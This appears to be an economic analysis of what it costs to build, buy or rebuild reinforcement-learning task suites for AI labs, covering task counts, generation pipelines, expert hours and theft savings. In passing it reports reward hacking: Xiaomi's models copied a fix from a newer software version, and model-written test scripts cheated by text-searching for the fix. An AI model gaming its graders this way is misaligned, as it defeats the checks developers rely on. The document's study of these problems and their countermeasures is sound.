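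With 50 reviewers and five rounds of repairs, the 10,000 tasks would take about three months. If the second review overran by a factor of three, as the AgentHorizon hours did, the total would be closer to six months. Those estimates leave out the time to build complicated application replicas and train reviewers, so a rival without an experienced team might need most of a year. It could start training models within weeks, once the first few hundred tasks were ready.

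## How many tasks a suite holds, and how much of it models can write

The estimate that a rival would need several months to build a suite assumes 10,000 tasks. Published counts range from under 2,000 to more than 800,000, and the task count is the most uncertain part of the estimate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose their totals, so the best evidence comes from technical reports by Chinese developers and NVIDIA on models that anyone can download.

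### Published counts

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives one of the clearest breakdowns of the tasks used to train a model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained the model on 85,267 tasks that involve using tools. Of these, 50,275 were questions to answer by searching the web, 24,667 were coding tasks and 5,908 were problems to solve by running code in a notebook. The other 4,417 were general jobs, such as planning a trip, spread over 1,827 environments. The total excludes tasks the model does without tools, such as ordinary mathematics problems.

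A month later the phone maker Xiaomi listed 320,000 tasks in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). Its coding run used about 120,000 environments, the same as the number of coding and terminal tasks on the list, so Xiaomi probably used each task about once, much as Cursor does.

Alibaba's Qwen team has the largest totals. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes turning public code into 807,693 coding tasks. The team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes making about 800,000 by a different method, putting bugs into existing projects. The two totals are close enough to suggest a mix-up, but if the sets are separate, Alibaba had about 1.6 million coding tasks by March 2026.

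Other developers count environments instead. Zhipu AI built over 10,000 for the software engineering part of *GLM-5*, and the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports over 100,000 in 12 programming languages. NVIDIA trained the model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) on only 21, but each of NVIDIA's environments covers a whole kind of work, such as using a terminal, and can supply many tasks. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi mentions thousands of environments for office work alone.

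| Source and date | Count | How the developer made them |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3.2*, December 2025 | 85,267 tasks | Coding tasks from GitHub; models wrote the search and general tasks |
| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, January 2026 | 320,000 tasks (120,000 coding and terminal, 150,000 search, 50,000 general) | 90,000 from GitHub; models wrote the rest |
| *GLM-5*, February 2026 | Over 10,000 software environments | Real bug reports and fixes |
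| Chen and colleagues, February 2026 | 807,693 coding tasks | Real changes on GitHub |
| *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, March 2026 | About 800,000 coding tasks | Bugs added to open datasets |
| *Nemotron 3 Super*, April 2026 | 21 environments, 37 datasets | Mixed; most of the environments are public |
| *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, July 2026 | Over 100,000 coding environments | Automated builds of real projects |
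| *MiMo-V2.6*, October 2026 | Thousands of office environments | Models build the software and write the tasks |

The figure reported for Moonshot is a count of sandboxes rather than tasks. The newsletter writer codepointer reports in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* that the company trained its Kimi K3 model in 51 million sandboxes. If each sandbox held one attempt at a task, eight attempts per task would mean about 6.4 million tasks, and the 320 attempts that Mechanize assumed would mean about 160,000.

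### What the counts reveal about closed labs

A bigger collection of tasks doesn't reliably produce a better model. Xiaomi had almost five times as many coding tasks as DeepSeek, but their models scored 73.4% and 73.1% on SWE-bench Verified. The comparison is rough, because each company ran its own test and the models differ in size and training, but it suggests that a lab with a better model doesn't necessarily have more tasks.

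The number also depends on how much the developer knew about each task before using it. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes further training of Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code on only 1,700 expert-built tasks. But Moonshot had already trained the model, so those tasks added to a suite and couldn't have replaced one.

The counts give a believable minimum. Anthropic and OpenAI could run the same kind of pipeline over the same public code, so each surely holds tens of thousands of coding tasks and could easily hold hundreds of thousands. For tasks bought from vendors, spending is a better guide. If Anthropic spent $300 million in 2026 at $1,000 a task, it bought at most 300,000 tasks, and fewer if some of the money went to replicas.

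The Chinese task counts can't show how a closed lab's suite divides between machine-made tasks and tasks written by professionals. The split matters a great deal, because a machine-made coding task costs far less.

### How a pipeline turns public code into tasks

Programmers share code on the website GitHub, where a proposed change to a project is called a pull request. Many pull requests fix a reported bug and add a test for it, so they already contain most of a training task. Chen and colleagues collected 33.3 million of them from 2021 to 2025. They dropped the ones that were very large or had no tests, and favoured those linked to a bug report. That left about 1 million, which they processed as follows:

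1. A model separates the fix from the tests.
2. An AI agent installs the project with the new tests added, and writes a script that runs them.
3. A program runs the script on the broken and the fixed versions of the project. The script has to fail on the broken version and pass on the fixed one. If it doesn't, the agent tries again.
4. Another check rejects scripts that cheat, for example by searching the source files for the text of the fix without running any code.

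On a sample, letting the agent retry raised the success rate from 82.6% to 94%. The check for cheating also matters. On a set of 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote scripts that told the two versions apart 85% of the time, but about 7 percentage points of that came from cheating. In the full run, 75.9% of attempts produced a usable task. Counting everything it discarded, the team got about one task for every 41 pull requests it collected.

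Other developers have had lower yields. KAT-Coder's developers started with a build success rate of 16.5% and raised it to 57.2% by giving their agent better support for installing software and running tests. Xiaomi reached 70% in eight languages.

The other method starts with a working project and breaks it. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) had an agent install each of 128 Python projects and run its tests. A person then spent about eight minutes per project checking the installation steps and setting up a program to read the test results. Software then created the bugs. A model wrote faulty versions of functions, or rewrote functions from their descriptions without seeing the originals. A simple program deleted conditions at random, such as the line in a date library that handles century years. The pipeline also undid old improvements and combined small bugs into larger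 ones.

It kept a bug only if at least one test that used to pass now failed. About half of the candidates met this condition, including 97% of combined bugs, 56% of bugs a model was asked to write and 34% of undone improvements. Finally, a model wrote a bug report for the person or AI that would have to fix the bug.

Neither method ensures that a task suits the model being trained. DeepSeek kept a general task only if at least one of 100 attempts at it succeeded. Chen and colleagues first ran their starting model on the tasks and removed those that were too easy or too hard.

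### Is a machine-made suite nearly free?

Making the tasks costs very little. Yang and colleagues spent $1,360 on 50,137 tasks, or about 2.7 cents each. That includes bug reports for only 10,000 tasks, and writing the rest at 2.54 cents each would bring the total to about $2,400, or 5 cents a task. One member of the team also spent about 20 hours on the work. At $143 an hour, the rate a lab would pay for an expert through a vendor, that time would cost $2,860, more than all the computing, and bring the full cost to about 10.5 cents a task.

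Harder tasks cost more, but still not much. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) describes a pipeline for long terminal tasks that started with 136 environments and produced 105 accepted tasks for $113.66, or $1.08 each, excluding the cost of testing models on them. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) compares four ways of generating terminal tasks, which used between 2.27 million and 2.88 million tokens per 100 tasks. At $15 per million tokens, that is 34 to 43 cents a task.

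Finding out which tasks are good costs more than making them. Yang and colleagues let an AI agent spend up to $2 on each attempt to solve a task, so one attempt at every task in their collection could cost $100,000, about 40 times as much as making the tasks.

Xiaomi's current process is an example of careful checking. The company reruns each task's tests eight times to see whether the result is stable. A coding agent then attempts the task four times, and a second agent reads all four attempts and independently judges whether each is correct. If its verdict differs from the grader's, the task goes back for review.

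The table below shows the cost of four such attempts plus 64 more to measure the pass rate. It gives the cost at Mechanize's 2025 figure of $1.50 per coding rollout and at a third of that, in case customer prices are three times the cost of the compute, as Greenblatt suggested. It assumes half of the candidates survive.

| Cost per candidate | At $1.50 a rollout | At $0.50 a rollout |
|---|---|---|
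| Making the task | $1 | $1 |
| Four attempts for the audit | $6 | $2 |
| 64 attempts to measure the pass rate | $96 | $32 |
| Total | $103 | $35 |
| Cost per task kept, if half survive | $206 | $70 |

The table leaves out the agent that reads the attempts. But a sensible developer would run the four attempts first and drop the bad tasks before paying for the other 64. It could also use the 64 attempts as the first round of training on the tasks it keeps, so they wouldn't be an extra cost. A developer that paid only for the four attempts would spend $6 to $14 per task kept. (The totals would be higher for long tasks, since the cost of a rollout grows with its length.)

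A fully checked coding task might therefore cost between a few dollars and $200, while vendors usually charge $200 to $2,000. Building 100,000 tasks this way would cost between $0.6 million and $21 million. For a frontier lab, the lower end could fairly be called "nearly free", but the upper end could not.

People also have to build the pipeline. The Qwen team hasn't said how much labour SWE-Universe took, but the paper has 19 authors. If each worked on it for three months at a cost of $1 million a year, the labour would cost $4.75 million, or about $6 a task. The time and pay are guesses. A rival that wanted only 10,000 tasks would have a similar total labour cost, so each task would cost far more.

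### Graders for work other than coding

Coding suits this approach because projects come with tests. In other fields, a pipeline has to create the grader as well, and it works best when an answer is hard to find but easy to check.

To create DeepSeek's trip-planning tasks, for example, an agent fills a small database with hotels, restaurants and attractions, and writes tools for searching it. It then invents a simple task with a solution and a checking program, and makes the task harder step by step. One prompt asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated city, hotel or restaurant. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, lunch and dinner that day must cost less than 350 yuan in total. Such a plan is difficult to work out, but a program can check it instantly because every condition refers to something in the database.

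For search questions, an agent starts with an obscure subject, explores it, and combines what it finds into a question and a reference answer. Several other agents then try to answer the question. DeepSeek keeps it only if they all get it wrong and the reference answer passes repeated checks. The checks are essential because every agent would also be marked wrong if the reference answer were wrong.

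Some graders use work that others have already done. Xiaomi trains models to reproduce security flaws from OSS-Fuzz, a public source of tens of thousands of flaws that people have confirmed by hand. A simple program checks that the model has triggered the right type of flaw in the right place.

Office tasks are harder to generate automatically. Xiaomi has agents collect or generate a set of business files, build local imitations of the software a worker would use, and check that names, dates and totals agree across the files. Each grader is a list of yes-or-no checks, with code handling those about database values or file formats and a model judging the rest. Xiaomi also writes plausible but wrong solutions to test whether the grader accepts them. This suggests that models can build some application replicas for much less than vendors charge, at least when the replica only has to support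 certain operations. Xiaomi hasn't published what its replicas cost.

DeepSeek goes further and trains the model to write tasks, rewarding it for tasks that are both difficult and free of serious flaws. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company calls this ability "far from perfect", but it credits better data and environments with essentially all of the model's gains from post-training. This is evidence against Foody's view that a model can't write good criteria for its own mistakes, although DeepSeek also builds many of its tasks from work sessions and failures it collects from employees and outside partners. A rival can't generate that material, but it can ask its own staff for the same thing.

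DeepSeek acknowledges that its model still trails much larger models on science tasks that need expert knowledge. Size could be part of the reason, but science is also the hardest area to cover with a pipeline, because a test can't show whether an experiment is worth doing, and a model that lacks the knowledge to do a task will probably write a poor grader for it. Xiaomi, which has five ways of generating coding tasks, also still buys licensed data from vendors. Rival builders will probably still need experts for law, medicine, finance and science, at least for tasks where two competent people might disagree about the answer.

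### Quality, variety and what models learn

Automatic checks miss many faults. Chen and colleagues admit that some of their tasks have vague descriptions and that some tests don't match the descriptions. They built an agent to judge quality, but it agreed with human judges only 79% of the time, so a pipeline that relied on it would misjudge about one task in five. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also reports that a task can run perfectly and still be useless because the prompt doesn't give the model enough information to satisfy the grader. Beam's developers rewrote the descriptions they could repair and discarded the tasks they couldn't fix.

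Preventing reward hacking also takes repeated work. Xiaomi's models learned to install a newer version of the software they were supposed to repair and copy the fix from it. The company removed later versions from the project's history and cut off network access, then set a separate agent to look for other ways to cheat. The agent found many that hadn't come up in training. Xiaomi blocked them and reran the agent several times, until it found no more. Most of this work is computing time, but someone has to design the search and decide when to stop.

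Machine-made tasks can also be too shallow. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* reports that the median number of turns a model needed to finish a task was 5 to 9 for existing sets of synthetic terminal tasks and 45 for the paper's new tasks. In 26 of 35 pairs of old and new tasks built from the same environments, a single turn was enough to finish the old task. So a pipeline can produce deep tasks, but older collections contain few.

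A suite with many tasks can also lack variety. The 50,137 tasks in SWE-smith come from only 128 projects, and one project supplied 2,277 of them. SWE-Universe has about 15 tasks per project. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* warns that relying heavily on synthetic data can make a model too specialised. The warning is about an earlier stage of training, but the same could easily happen in reinforcement learning.

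Yet models do learn from these tasks. Reinforcement learning on tasks from SWE-Universe raised a small Qwen model's score on a multilingual coding benchmark from about 32% to 42%. *QUEST* (2026) describes research agents trained entirely on synthetic tasks. It claims that the largest, with 35 billion parameters, approaches or beats closed agents on eight benchmarks.

Yang and colleagues came closest to directly comparing real and artificial bugs. They trained a small model on successful attempts at each kind of task, then tested it on SWE-bench Verified.

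| Where the bug came from | Tasks solved after training |
|---|---|
| Undoing a real improvement | 9.2% |
| Model rewrote the function from its description | 8.8% |
| Simple program changed the code | 8.6% |
| Model was asked to add a bug | 5.7% |

The margins of error are about 1.5 to 1.8 points, so the first three are effectively equal. Asking a model for a bug gave clearly worse results, although it produced more tasks than any other method. Bug reports written by a model were as useful as the originals. These scores are very low, however, and the training imitated good attempts instead of using reinforcement learning, so the result might not hold for a frontier model.

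Gains from training on expert-made tasks look similar in size. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports that training an NVIDIA model on tasks from professionals raised its average pass rate from 14.8% to 27.5% across 600 office tasks in the benchmark AutomationBench. The gain was 23 points in human resources but 5 in customer support, which could be chance. Mercor's tasks produced a comparable improvement in a different model on a different test.

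DeepSeek claims that its model matches closed frontier models on AutomationBench after training on machine-made environments. The company tested the model itself, and probably trained it with far more compute than the expert-task experiments used. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that a professional must write every task for ordinary office work. Expert tasks may have the advantage that a lab needs fewer of them, which would save compute and time.

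### What a rival can download

A rival could start from public collections of coding tasks with working environments, including SWE-smith (about 50,000 tasks), SWE-rebench (over 21,000), R2E-Gym (4,600) and SWE-Gym (2,400). Together they hold roughly 78,000 tasks, about three times as many coding tasks as DeepSeek used for V3.2, though some may overlap. Storage costs little if the tasks share environments. SWE-smith takes up 295 gigabytes, while SWE-Gym, which has far fewer tasks, takes up 6 terabytes.

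Free material exists outside coding too. NVIDIA has released most of the 21 environments it used for Nemotron 3 Super through its NeMo Gym library. The environments on Prime Intellect's hub are also public, and Barber and Denain note that they run on a lightweight library without the containers that most coding environments need. Prime Intellect's bounties also cover AI research, such as training a small language model as quickly as possible, and environments that let a model use outside tools.

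Several model developers use public task collections. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a model for scientific work, takes its coding and terminal tasks from them. Xiaomi filters public tasks and adds them to its own. The Qwen team built its 800,000 tasks starting from four open collections, including SWE-smith.

Free tasks are less useful to a rival near the frontier. Many were built for weaker models, so a current model may solve them nearly every time and learn little. Their solutions are often online, which makes reward hacking more likely. Several environments on Prime Intellect's hub are versions of well-known benchmarks, and a lab that trains on them can no longer trust its scores on those benchmarks.

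The environments stay useful longer than the tasks. A rival could discard every bug in SWE-smith, keep the 128 working projects, and have a current model create harder bugs. It could do the same with SWE-rebench. It would then avoid having to get other people's software to install and run, the step where many automated builds fail.

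## Three worked estimates of the rebuild bill

A rival that starts from free coding projects still has to pay for everything that nobody gives away. One formula covers the bill:

C = E·e + H·(h + q) + A·a + S

C is the total cost in dollars. E is the number of application replicas the rival buys, and e is their average price. H is the number of tasks that people write, h is the cost of each one, and q is what the rival spends to check each one itself. A is the number of tasks that software generates, and a is the cost of each one that passes checking. S is what the rival pays its own staff. The sum excludes months because they don't convert into dollars.

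We can estimate h from vendors' prices, or from hours of work and hourly pay. Dividing a reported budget by h gives the number of tasks it could have bought. The three calculations below include only replicas and tasks written by people. Software-made tasks, the rival's own checks and its staff are covered afterwards.

### Buying every task

Vendors usually charge $200 to $2,000 per task, according to Barber and Denain's interviewees. The number of tasks is an assumption.

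| Tasks bought | At $200 each | At $2,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $2m | $20m |
| 100,000 | $20m | $200m |
| 500,000 | $100m | $1bn |

Replicas add to the cost of the tasks. Suppose the rival buys 300 simple website replicas at $20,000 each, for $6 million, and 50 copies of complicated products at $300,000 each, for $15 million. The total is $21 million. The 300 is in line with Kourabi and Patel's report that OpenAI bought hundreds of websites, but the 50 is a guess. The replicas cost ten times as much as the tasks in the cheapest corner of the grid, and add 2% to the cost in the most expensive corner.

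The quoted prices are probably for exclusive sales, which cost four to five times as much as shared ones. If so, a rival willing to accept shared tasks would pay $20 million to $25 million for 100,000 tasks priced at $1,000. If the quoted prices are for shared sales, the same tasks would cost $400 million to $500 million with exclusivity. Applying that premium to the most expensive case in the grid, 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each, gives $4 billion to $5 billion, at least four times the budget that Anthropic reportedly discussed. So either the $2,000 price already includes exclusivity or no lab has bought half a million tasks at that level.

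The grid also assumes that every task works. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), a test of AI agents on business spreadsheets, started with about 400 candidate tasks, each reviewed by two finance professionals who had not worked on it. Only 225 passed the first round. The team repaired 96 and dropped about 80, a fifth of the total. A rival that paid for every delivery and discarded a fifth would have to order 125,000 tasks to keep 100,000, which would raise the bill by 25%. A contract that made the vendor replace bad tasks would avoid the extra cost but not the delay.

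The vendors could probably handle an order of this size. A rival that spent $100 million over nine months would spend about $33 million a quarter, or roughly 33 contracts of $1 million or seven of $5 million. Barber and Denain's interviewees described contracts of these sizes as common.

### Paying by the hour

If a task takes ten hours and experts earn $100 an hour, slightly above Mercor's reported average, 100,000 tasks would take a million hours and cost $100 million in pay. 茄子 relays that Mercor pays contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, so a vendor paying out the same share would bill about $150 million.

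The ten hours is a guess, but it is close to a good measurement. Shen and colleagues built 300 computer-use tasks, each with an instruction, a program that sets up the starting state and a grader. Thirty graduate students in computer science spent about 2,400 hours making the tasks and another 400 double-checking them, or 9.3 hours per task. At that rate, 100,000 tasks take about 933,000 hours and cost $93 million in pay, or $140 million ($1,400 per task) through a vendor. The hours may not include programming the 18 replicas that 60% of the tasks depend on, so the $21 million for replicas still has to be added.

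Other projects give lower figures. *SpreadsheetBench 2* took over 1,500 expert hours for 321 released tasks, or about 4.7 hours each, but that excludes extra rounds of checking by the team and its data suppliers. A complete code translation in *ORCA* took 2.5 hours. Lù and colleagues' 7.15 hours covered a recorded demonstration but not a grader.

The amount of checking makes a large difference to the bill. Having two people complete every task, the standard in *OSWorld 2.0*, adds about 3.2 hours per task, based on its median completion time of 1.6 hours. In *APEX-Agents*, experts who had not worked on the tasks re-solved 20% of them, at 1.37 hours each, and found a minor fault in 10% of that sample. This adds less than 0.3 hours per task when spread over the whole set. For 100,000 tasks, having two people complete every task would cost $48 million, while re-solving a 20% sample would cost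 about $4 million.

| Basis for the hours | Hours per task | Hours for 100,000 tasks | Bill at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ORCA*, project-level | 2.5 | 250,000 | $38m |
| *SpreadsheetBench 2* | 4.7 | 467,000 | $70m |
| Lù and colleagues | 7.15 | 715,000 | $107m |
| Shen and colleagues | 9.3 | 933,000 | $140m |
| Round assumption | 10 | 1,000,000 | $150m |
| Shen and colleagues, plus two full re-solves | 12.5 | 1,253,000 | $188m |

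Few of the people who do this work do it full time. The 30 students averaged about 93 hours each over two months, or roughly 11 hours a week, and Mercor's contractors average about nine. At nine hours a week, 2,000 contractors would need about a year to supply the 933,000 hours, while 2,000 people working full time could supply a million in about three months. Finishing in twelve weeks would take about 8,600 contractors at nine hours a week, more than a quarter of the people who work through Mercor in a typical week.

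The table assumes that people write every task separately, which may be wrong. In his AI Alignment Forum post, Ryan Greenblatt tentatively guessed that a high-quality new class of environments takes engineers "around a few days". If that means 24 hours of work, a class costs $3,600 at the same rate. If each class yields 100 usable tasks, each task costs $36. A rival could then make 100,000 tasks for under $4 million, but they would come from only 1,000 classes and resemble each other closely. Erdil and colleagues consider such tasks a waste of computing power. How similar tasks can be before the model stops learning from them is an open question, and it affects the labour bill more than hourly pay does.

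### Working back from a budget

$1 billion buys 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each, or five million at $200. DeepSeek has reported about 85,000 tasks, Xiaomi 320,000, and Alibaba's Qwen team about 800,000 in each of two collections. So 500,000 is within the range of published collections, and five million is about six times the largest. But software made most of those tasks, and no developer has reported a number of expert-written tasks close to 500,000.

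At 9.3 hours each, 500,000 tasks would need about 4.7 million hours, roughly a third of what Mercor appears to buy in a year, so the whole industry could supply them. However, $200 a task buys only 1.3 hours of expert time, which is enough for simple tasks but not for the kind that Shen and colleagues built.

The third estimate is based on compute. Erdil and colleagues forecast that a lab would spend about $2,400 on compute over a task's life. At that rate, five million tasks would use $12 billion of compute, close to the roughly $13.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute for all purposes in the year to June 2026. With rollouts of the length they saw in August 2025, compute would cost $480 a task, or $2.4 billion in total. Half a million tasks would use between $240 million and $1.2 billion, which is much more plausible. If Anthropic did spend $1 billion, it probably got several hundred thousand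 tasks at most.

A lab's budget is a poor measure of replacement cost because it includes experiments that a rival may not have to repeat. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs for the models it released. It concludes that a competitor who learns what works from frontier labs could get similar results for a fraction of the cost. Buying tasks probably wastes less money than running experiments, but labs do commission kinds of tasks that turn out to be useless for training, and they don't publish which ones. A rival could avoid that waste only if it found out which kinds had worked.

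In the other direction, a budget for outside purchases misses what the lab's engineers built, and tasks drawn from its users.

Wing VC's estimate implies that Anthropic spent $80 million to $540 million on vendors' environments over two years, and the budget it reportedly discussed would bring the total to just over $1 billion. If we take $400 million as a middle figure and assume that half of it bought tasks still worth replacing, the replacement cost is $200 million. The one-half share is made up; a quarter would give $100 million, and three-quarters would give $300 million.

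### How far the three agree

With 100,000 tasks and the same replicas, the rebuild would cost $121 million if the tasks were bought at $1,000 each, or $161 million if the work were paid by the hour. The estimate based on the budget is $200 million for whatever Anthropic holds. The closeness of these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks.

Vendors base their prices on experts' hours and pay, so the purchase and labour estimates rest largely on the same facts. Both also assume 100,000 tasks, so an error in that number would change them by the same proportion. Only the budget estimate doesn't depend on it. $200 million would pay for the replicas and about 150,000 tasks at $1,200 each, the middle of the other two prices. This gives some support to 100,000 as a sensible number for one large buyer, if the invented half isn't far wrong.

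### What software-made tasks do to the bill

Software can make some of the tasks for far less. Published costs vary from about $1 to over $160 per task, largely because they cover different amounts of checking.

At the low end, *SCALECUA* (2026) reports a cost of $0.93 to $1.01 per accepted computer-use task. With at least 100 copies of the pipeline running, it produces about 35,000 candidates a day, so generating 100,000 candidates takes about three days. 94.5% of the pipeline's graders run, but those can still give the wrong score.

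*AutoGym* (2026) reports a cost of $2 to $8 per task, excluding human validation, which its developers did once as a separate study. The cost also depends on how strictly the pipeline filters tasks. In *EnactToM* (2026), which tests whether simulated agents can work out what others know, each attempt at generating a task costs $0.74, but the pipeline makes about 13 attempts for each task it keeps, so an accepted task costs $9.70.

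*daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete estimate. The team used agents to turn about 572,000 pull requests into 45,320 working coding environments for $891,000, or just under $20 each. Many were unusable for training. In one, a test accepted the first seven characters of an identifier when the bug report required all of it. In another, the bug report revealed the file and the text to change. The team spent another $576,000 running models against the environments and selecting by difficulty, which left about 9,000 good ones. The total was $1.47 million, or about $163 per good environment.

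| Tasks | Cost per task | What the cost covers |
|---|---|---|
| *SCALECUA*, computer use | about $1 | Generation and automatic checks |
| *AutoGym*, work with software tools | $2–$8 | Generation only |
| *EnactToM*, simulated agents | $9.70 | Generation, with about 12 in 13 discarded |
| Fu and colleagues, coding | about $20 | A working environment |
| Fu and colleagues, coding | about $163 | After selection by difficulty |

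The $163 figure is the safest for a rival to use, because it covers the cost of tasks of suitable difficulty. Fu and colleagues were choosing tasks for training by imitation, though, so a lab using reinforcement learning might keep a different set. They kept one environment in five. If the same share of Qwen's 807,693 coding tasks were useful, that would leave about 160,000.

Sharing also lowers the cost of the environments themselves. *CrossEnv* (2026) builds each new environment partly from the data and tools of earlier ones. One hundred environments yielded 51,566 candidate tasks and took about 206 million tokens to build, or 4,000 tokens per candidate. At $15 per million tokens, building all 100 would cost about $3,100. That excludes the cost of writing and accepting the tasks, but it is far less than the $2 million vendors charge for 100 website replicas.

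A rival can't simply replace every expert with an automated pipeline. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that a model asked to propose tasks produced unrealistic files, shallow sequences of unrelated steps and graders that failed to anticipate other valid solutions, so its proposals were used only as ideas. *Cowork-Gym* (2026), which generates office environments in bulk, warns that its tasks may not be representative despite their number. Few involve specialised desktop software, complex visual interfaces, audio or video. It also warns that its program-based graders can be brittle and its model-based ones too permissive. These weaknesses may shrink, since Xiaomi's automated process for *MiMo-V2.6* repairs inconsistencies in its software copies before writing any task.

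### Low, central and high figures

The table below applies the formula to both kinds of task. For each expert-written task, q is $276, which covers 1.2 hours of second review at $150 an hour and 64 trial rollouts at $1.50 each. The 1.2 hours is how long Lù and colleagues' reviewers took. The assumed staff cost is $1 million per person per year.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-written tasks | 10,000 × $400 = $4m | 100,000 × $1,000 = $100m | 500,000 × $2,000 = $1,000m |
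| Rival's own checks | $2.8m | $27.6m | $138m |
| Software-made tasks | 100,000 × $20 = $2m | 200,000 × $163 = $32.6m | 800,000 × $163 = $130.4m |
| Simple and complex replicas | 100 and 10: $5m | 300 and 50: $21m | 600 and 100: $42m |
| Staff | 20 for 6 months: $10m | 50 for 9 months: $37.5m | 100 for 18 months: $150m |
| **Total** | **$24m** | **$219m** | **$1.46bn** |
| **Time** | **6 months** | **9 months** | **18 months** |

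The central price of $1,000 is below the $1,400 implied by Shen and colleagues' hours because a training task can be a variation on an earlier one. The low case uses a price for shared tasks and does not select tasks by difficulty, so it applies to a rival that would accept a smaller, rougher suite.

The $24 million is a fairly safe lower bound. Wing VC thinks Anthropic was already spending tens of millions a year with vendors in 2025, and it would be surprising if matching a frontier lab's suite cost less than one year of that spending.

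The $219 million estimate deserves moderate confidence as an order of magnitude but very little as a precise number. There may be a two-in-three chance that the real cost of rebuilding a suite like Anthropic's or OpenAI's is within a factor of three of it, or about $70 million to $660 million.

A bill of $1.46 billion would require half a million expert tasks priced near the top of the usual range. That is possible for the largest buyer, but the chance of a higher bill is probably no more than one in ten. If the bill were higher, it would most likely be because the quoted prices were for shared tasks and the rival insisted on exclusivity.

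### Which inputs matter most

Changing one input at a time in the central case, while leaving the rest alone, gives these totals.

| Input | Change | Total bill |
|---|---|---|
| Number of expert-written tasks | 10,000 to 500,000 | $104m to $729m |
| Price of an expert-written task | $200 to $2,000 | $139m to $319m |
| Same price, if $1,000 is for shared tasks and the rival wants exclusivity | $5,000 | $619m |
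| Number of software-made tasks | 100,000 to 800,000 | $202m to $317m |
| Cost of a software-made task | $1 to $200 | $186m to $226m |
| Number of staff | 20 to 100 | $196m to $256m |
| Replicas | $5m to $42m in total | $203m to $240m |

The number of expert-written tasks affects the bill most, but it has the least evidence behind it. Several sources roughly agree on prices and hours. The terms of sale have the second-largest effect. The cost of a software-made task has little effect, since choosing between the disputed figures of $1 and $160 changes the bill by at most $40 million.

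The bill depends mainly on how many expert-written tasks the software-made ones replace. An expert-written task costs $1,276 including checks, about eight times as much as a software-made one. If the suite keeps its 300,000 tasks and experts write all of them, the bill is $441 million. If they write a tenth, it is $141 million, and if they write none, it is $107 million. Once experts write less than a tenth of the tasks, replicas and staff make up a large part of the cost, and better pipelines save little more.

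It is hard to say when a suite is complete, because more tasks may always be useful. Fu and colleagues found that their models' scores kept rising with the number of environments, with no sign of levelling off. But the trend was logarithmic, so each further gain took several times as many environments. A rival can stop earlier and give up a little performance, though a rich one might not want to.

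### Where the months come from

The schedule depends mainly on review capacity. At 1.2 hours per task, the second review of 100,000 expert-written tasks takes 120,000 hours. Fifty trusted reviewers working 35 hours a week would need 69 weeks, and 200 would need 17. The nine-month estimate assumes 200 reviewers, three months to recruit and train them, about five weeks of repairs, and a little slack. About 6,100 contractors working nine hours a week would have to write the tasks during the review period.

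The same arithmetic gives six months for 10,000 tasks with 50 reviewers, or about three months for a rival that already has a trained team. It gives a year and a half for 500,000 tasks with 300 reviewers. Adding software-generated tasks barely changes these times, because generating them takes only days.

These time estimates are less reliable than the cost estimates because they extrapolate from projects of a few hundred tasks to suites more than a hundred times larger. A threefold overrun, like the one Lù and colleagues' vendor had, would lengthen the second review in the central case from four months to a year.

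In a comment on Greenblatt's post, Vladimir Nesov wrote that Anthropic needed about a year and a half to match OpenAI's early chatbots. He expected companies to need about two years to do this kind of reinforcement learning well. Both periods include building training systems, which the rival here already has, so they are a reasonable upper limit on the time needed to rebuild the suite alone.

### Other published figures

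No lab, vendor or analyst has published a price for a complete rebuild, but a few published numbers can be compared with the central case. *AutoGym* estimates that experts charge $500 to $1,000 to write a task, including the environment, the grader and quality checks. At that rate, 100,000 tasks would cost $50 million to $100 million. *AutoGym*'s developers had a reason to choose a high figure, since it makes their own pipeline look cheaper. Even so, their estimate is below the $140 million calculated from Shen and colleagues' hours, so expert tasks may cost somewhat less than that labour calculation suggests.

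Greenblatt's example of a million environments at $1,000 each comes to $1 billion, close to the high case. He was describing what a lab could afford, and added that nobody knows how many environments companies want.

The central estimate also fits the argument about matching spending on tasks to spending on compute. It averages $730 for each of the 300,000 tasks, and Erdil and colleagues' assumptions give $480 to $2,400 of compute per task. A rival that paid this bill would spend 0.3 to 1.5 times as much on its tasks as on training with them, well above the tenth that Greenblatt expected.

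## What a thief would save

A rival that stole a suite like the one in the central estimate would save only part of the $219 million it would cost to rebuild. But the rival would also gain benefits that this figure leaves out, mainly time.

### What to subtract

A stolen task saves the rival nothing if the rival already has the same one, perhaps because both labs bought the same dataset or built tasks from the same public code. The calculation below assumes that the rival already has 15,000 of the 100,000 expert-written tasks, and that half of the 200,000 software-made tasks are of no use to it, mostly because it has built similar ones itself.

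Other tasks will be too hard or too easy for the thief's model. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees would discard tasks with a pass rate above 70%. The owner measured pass rates on its own model, so the thief has to run each task again on its model to find the unsuitable ones, at $96 for 64 attempts. It therefore saves $1,180 of the full $1,276 for each usable expert-written task. The calculation assumes that 25,000 of the expert-written tasks are unsuitable.

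The same applies to tasks generated by software. For each good coding environment, Fu and colleagues spent about $99 on building and $64 on running models to select for difficulty. A thief would save the $99 but have to repeat the selection.

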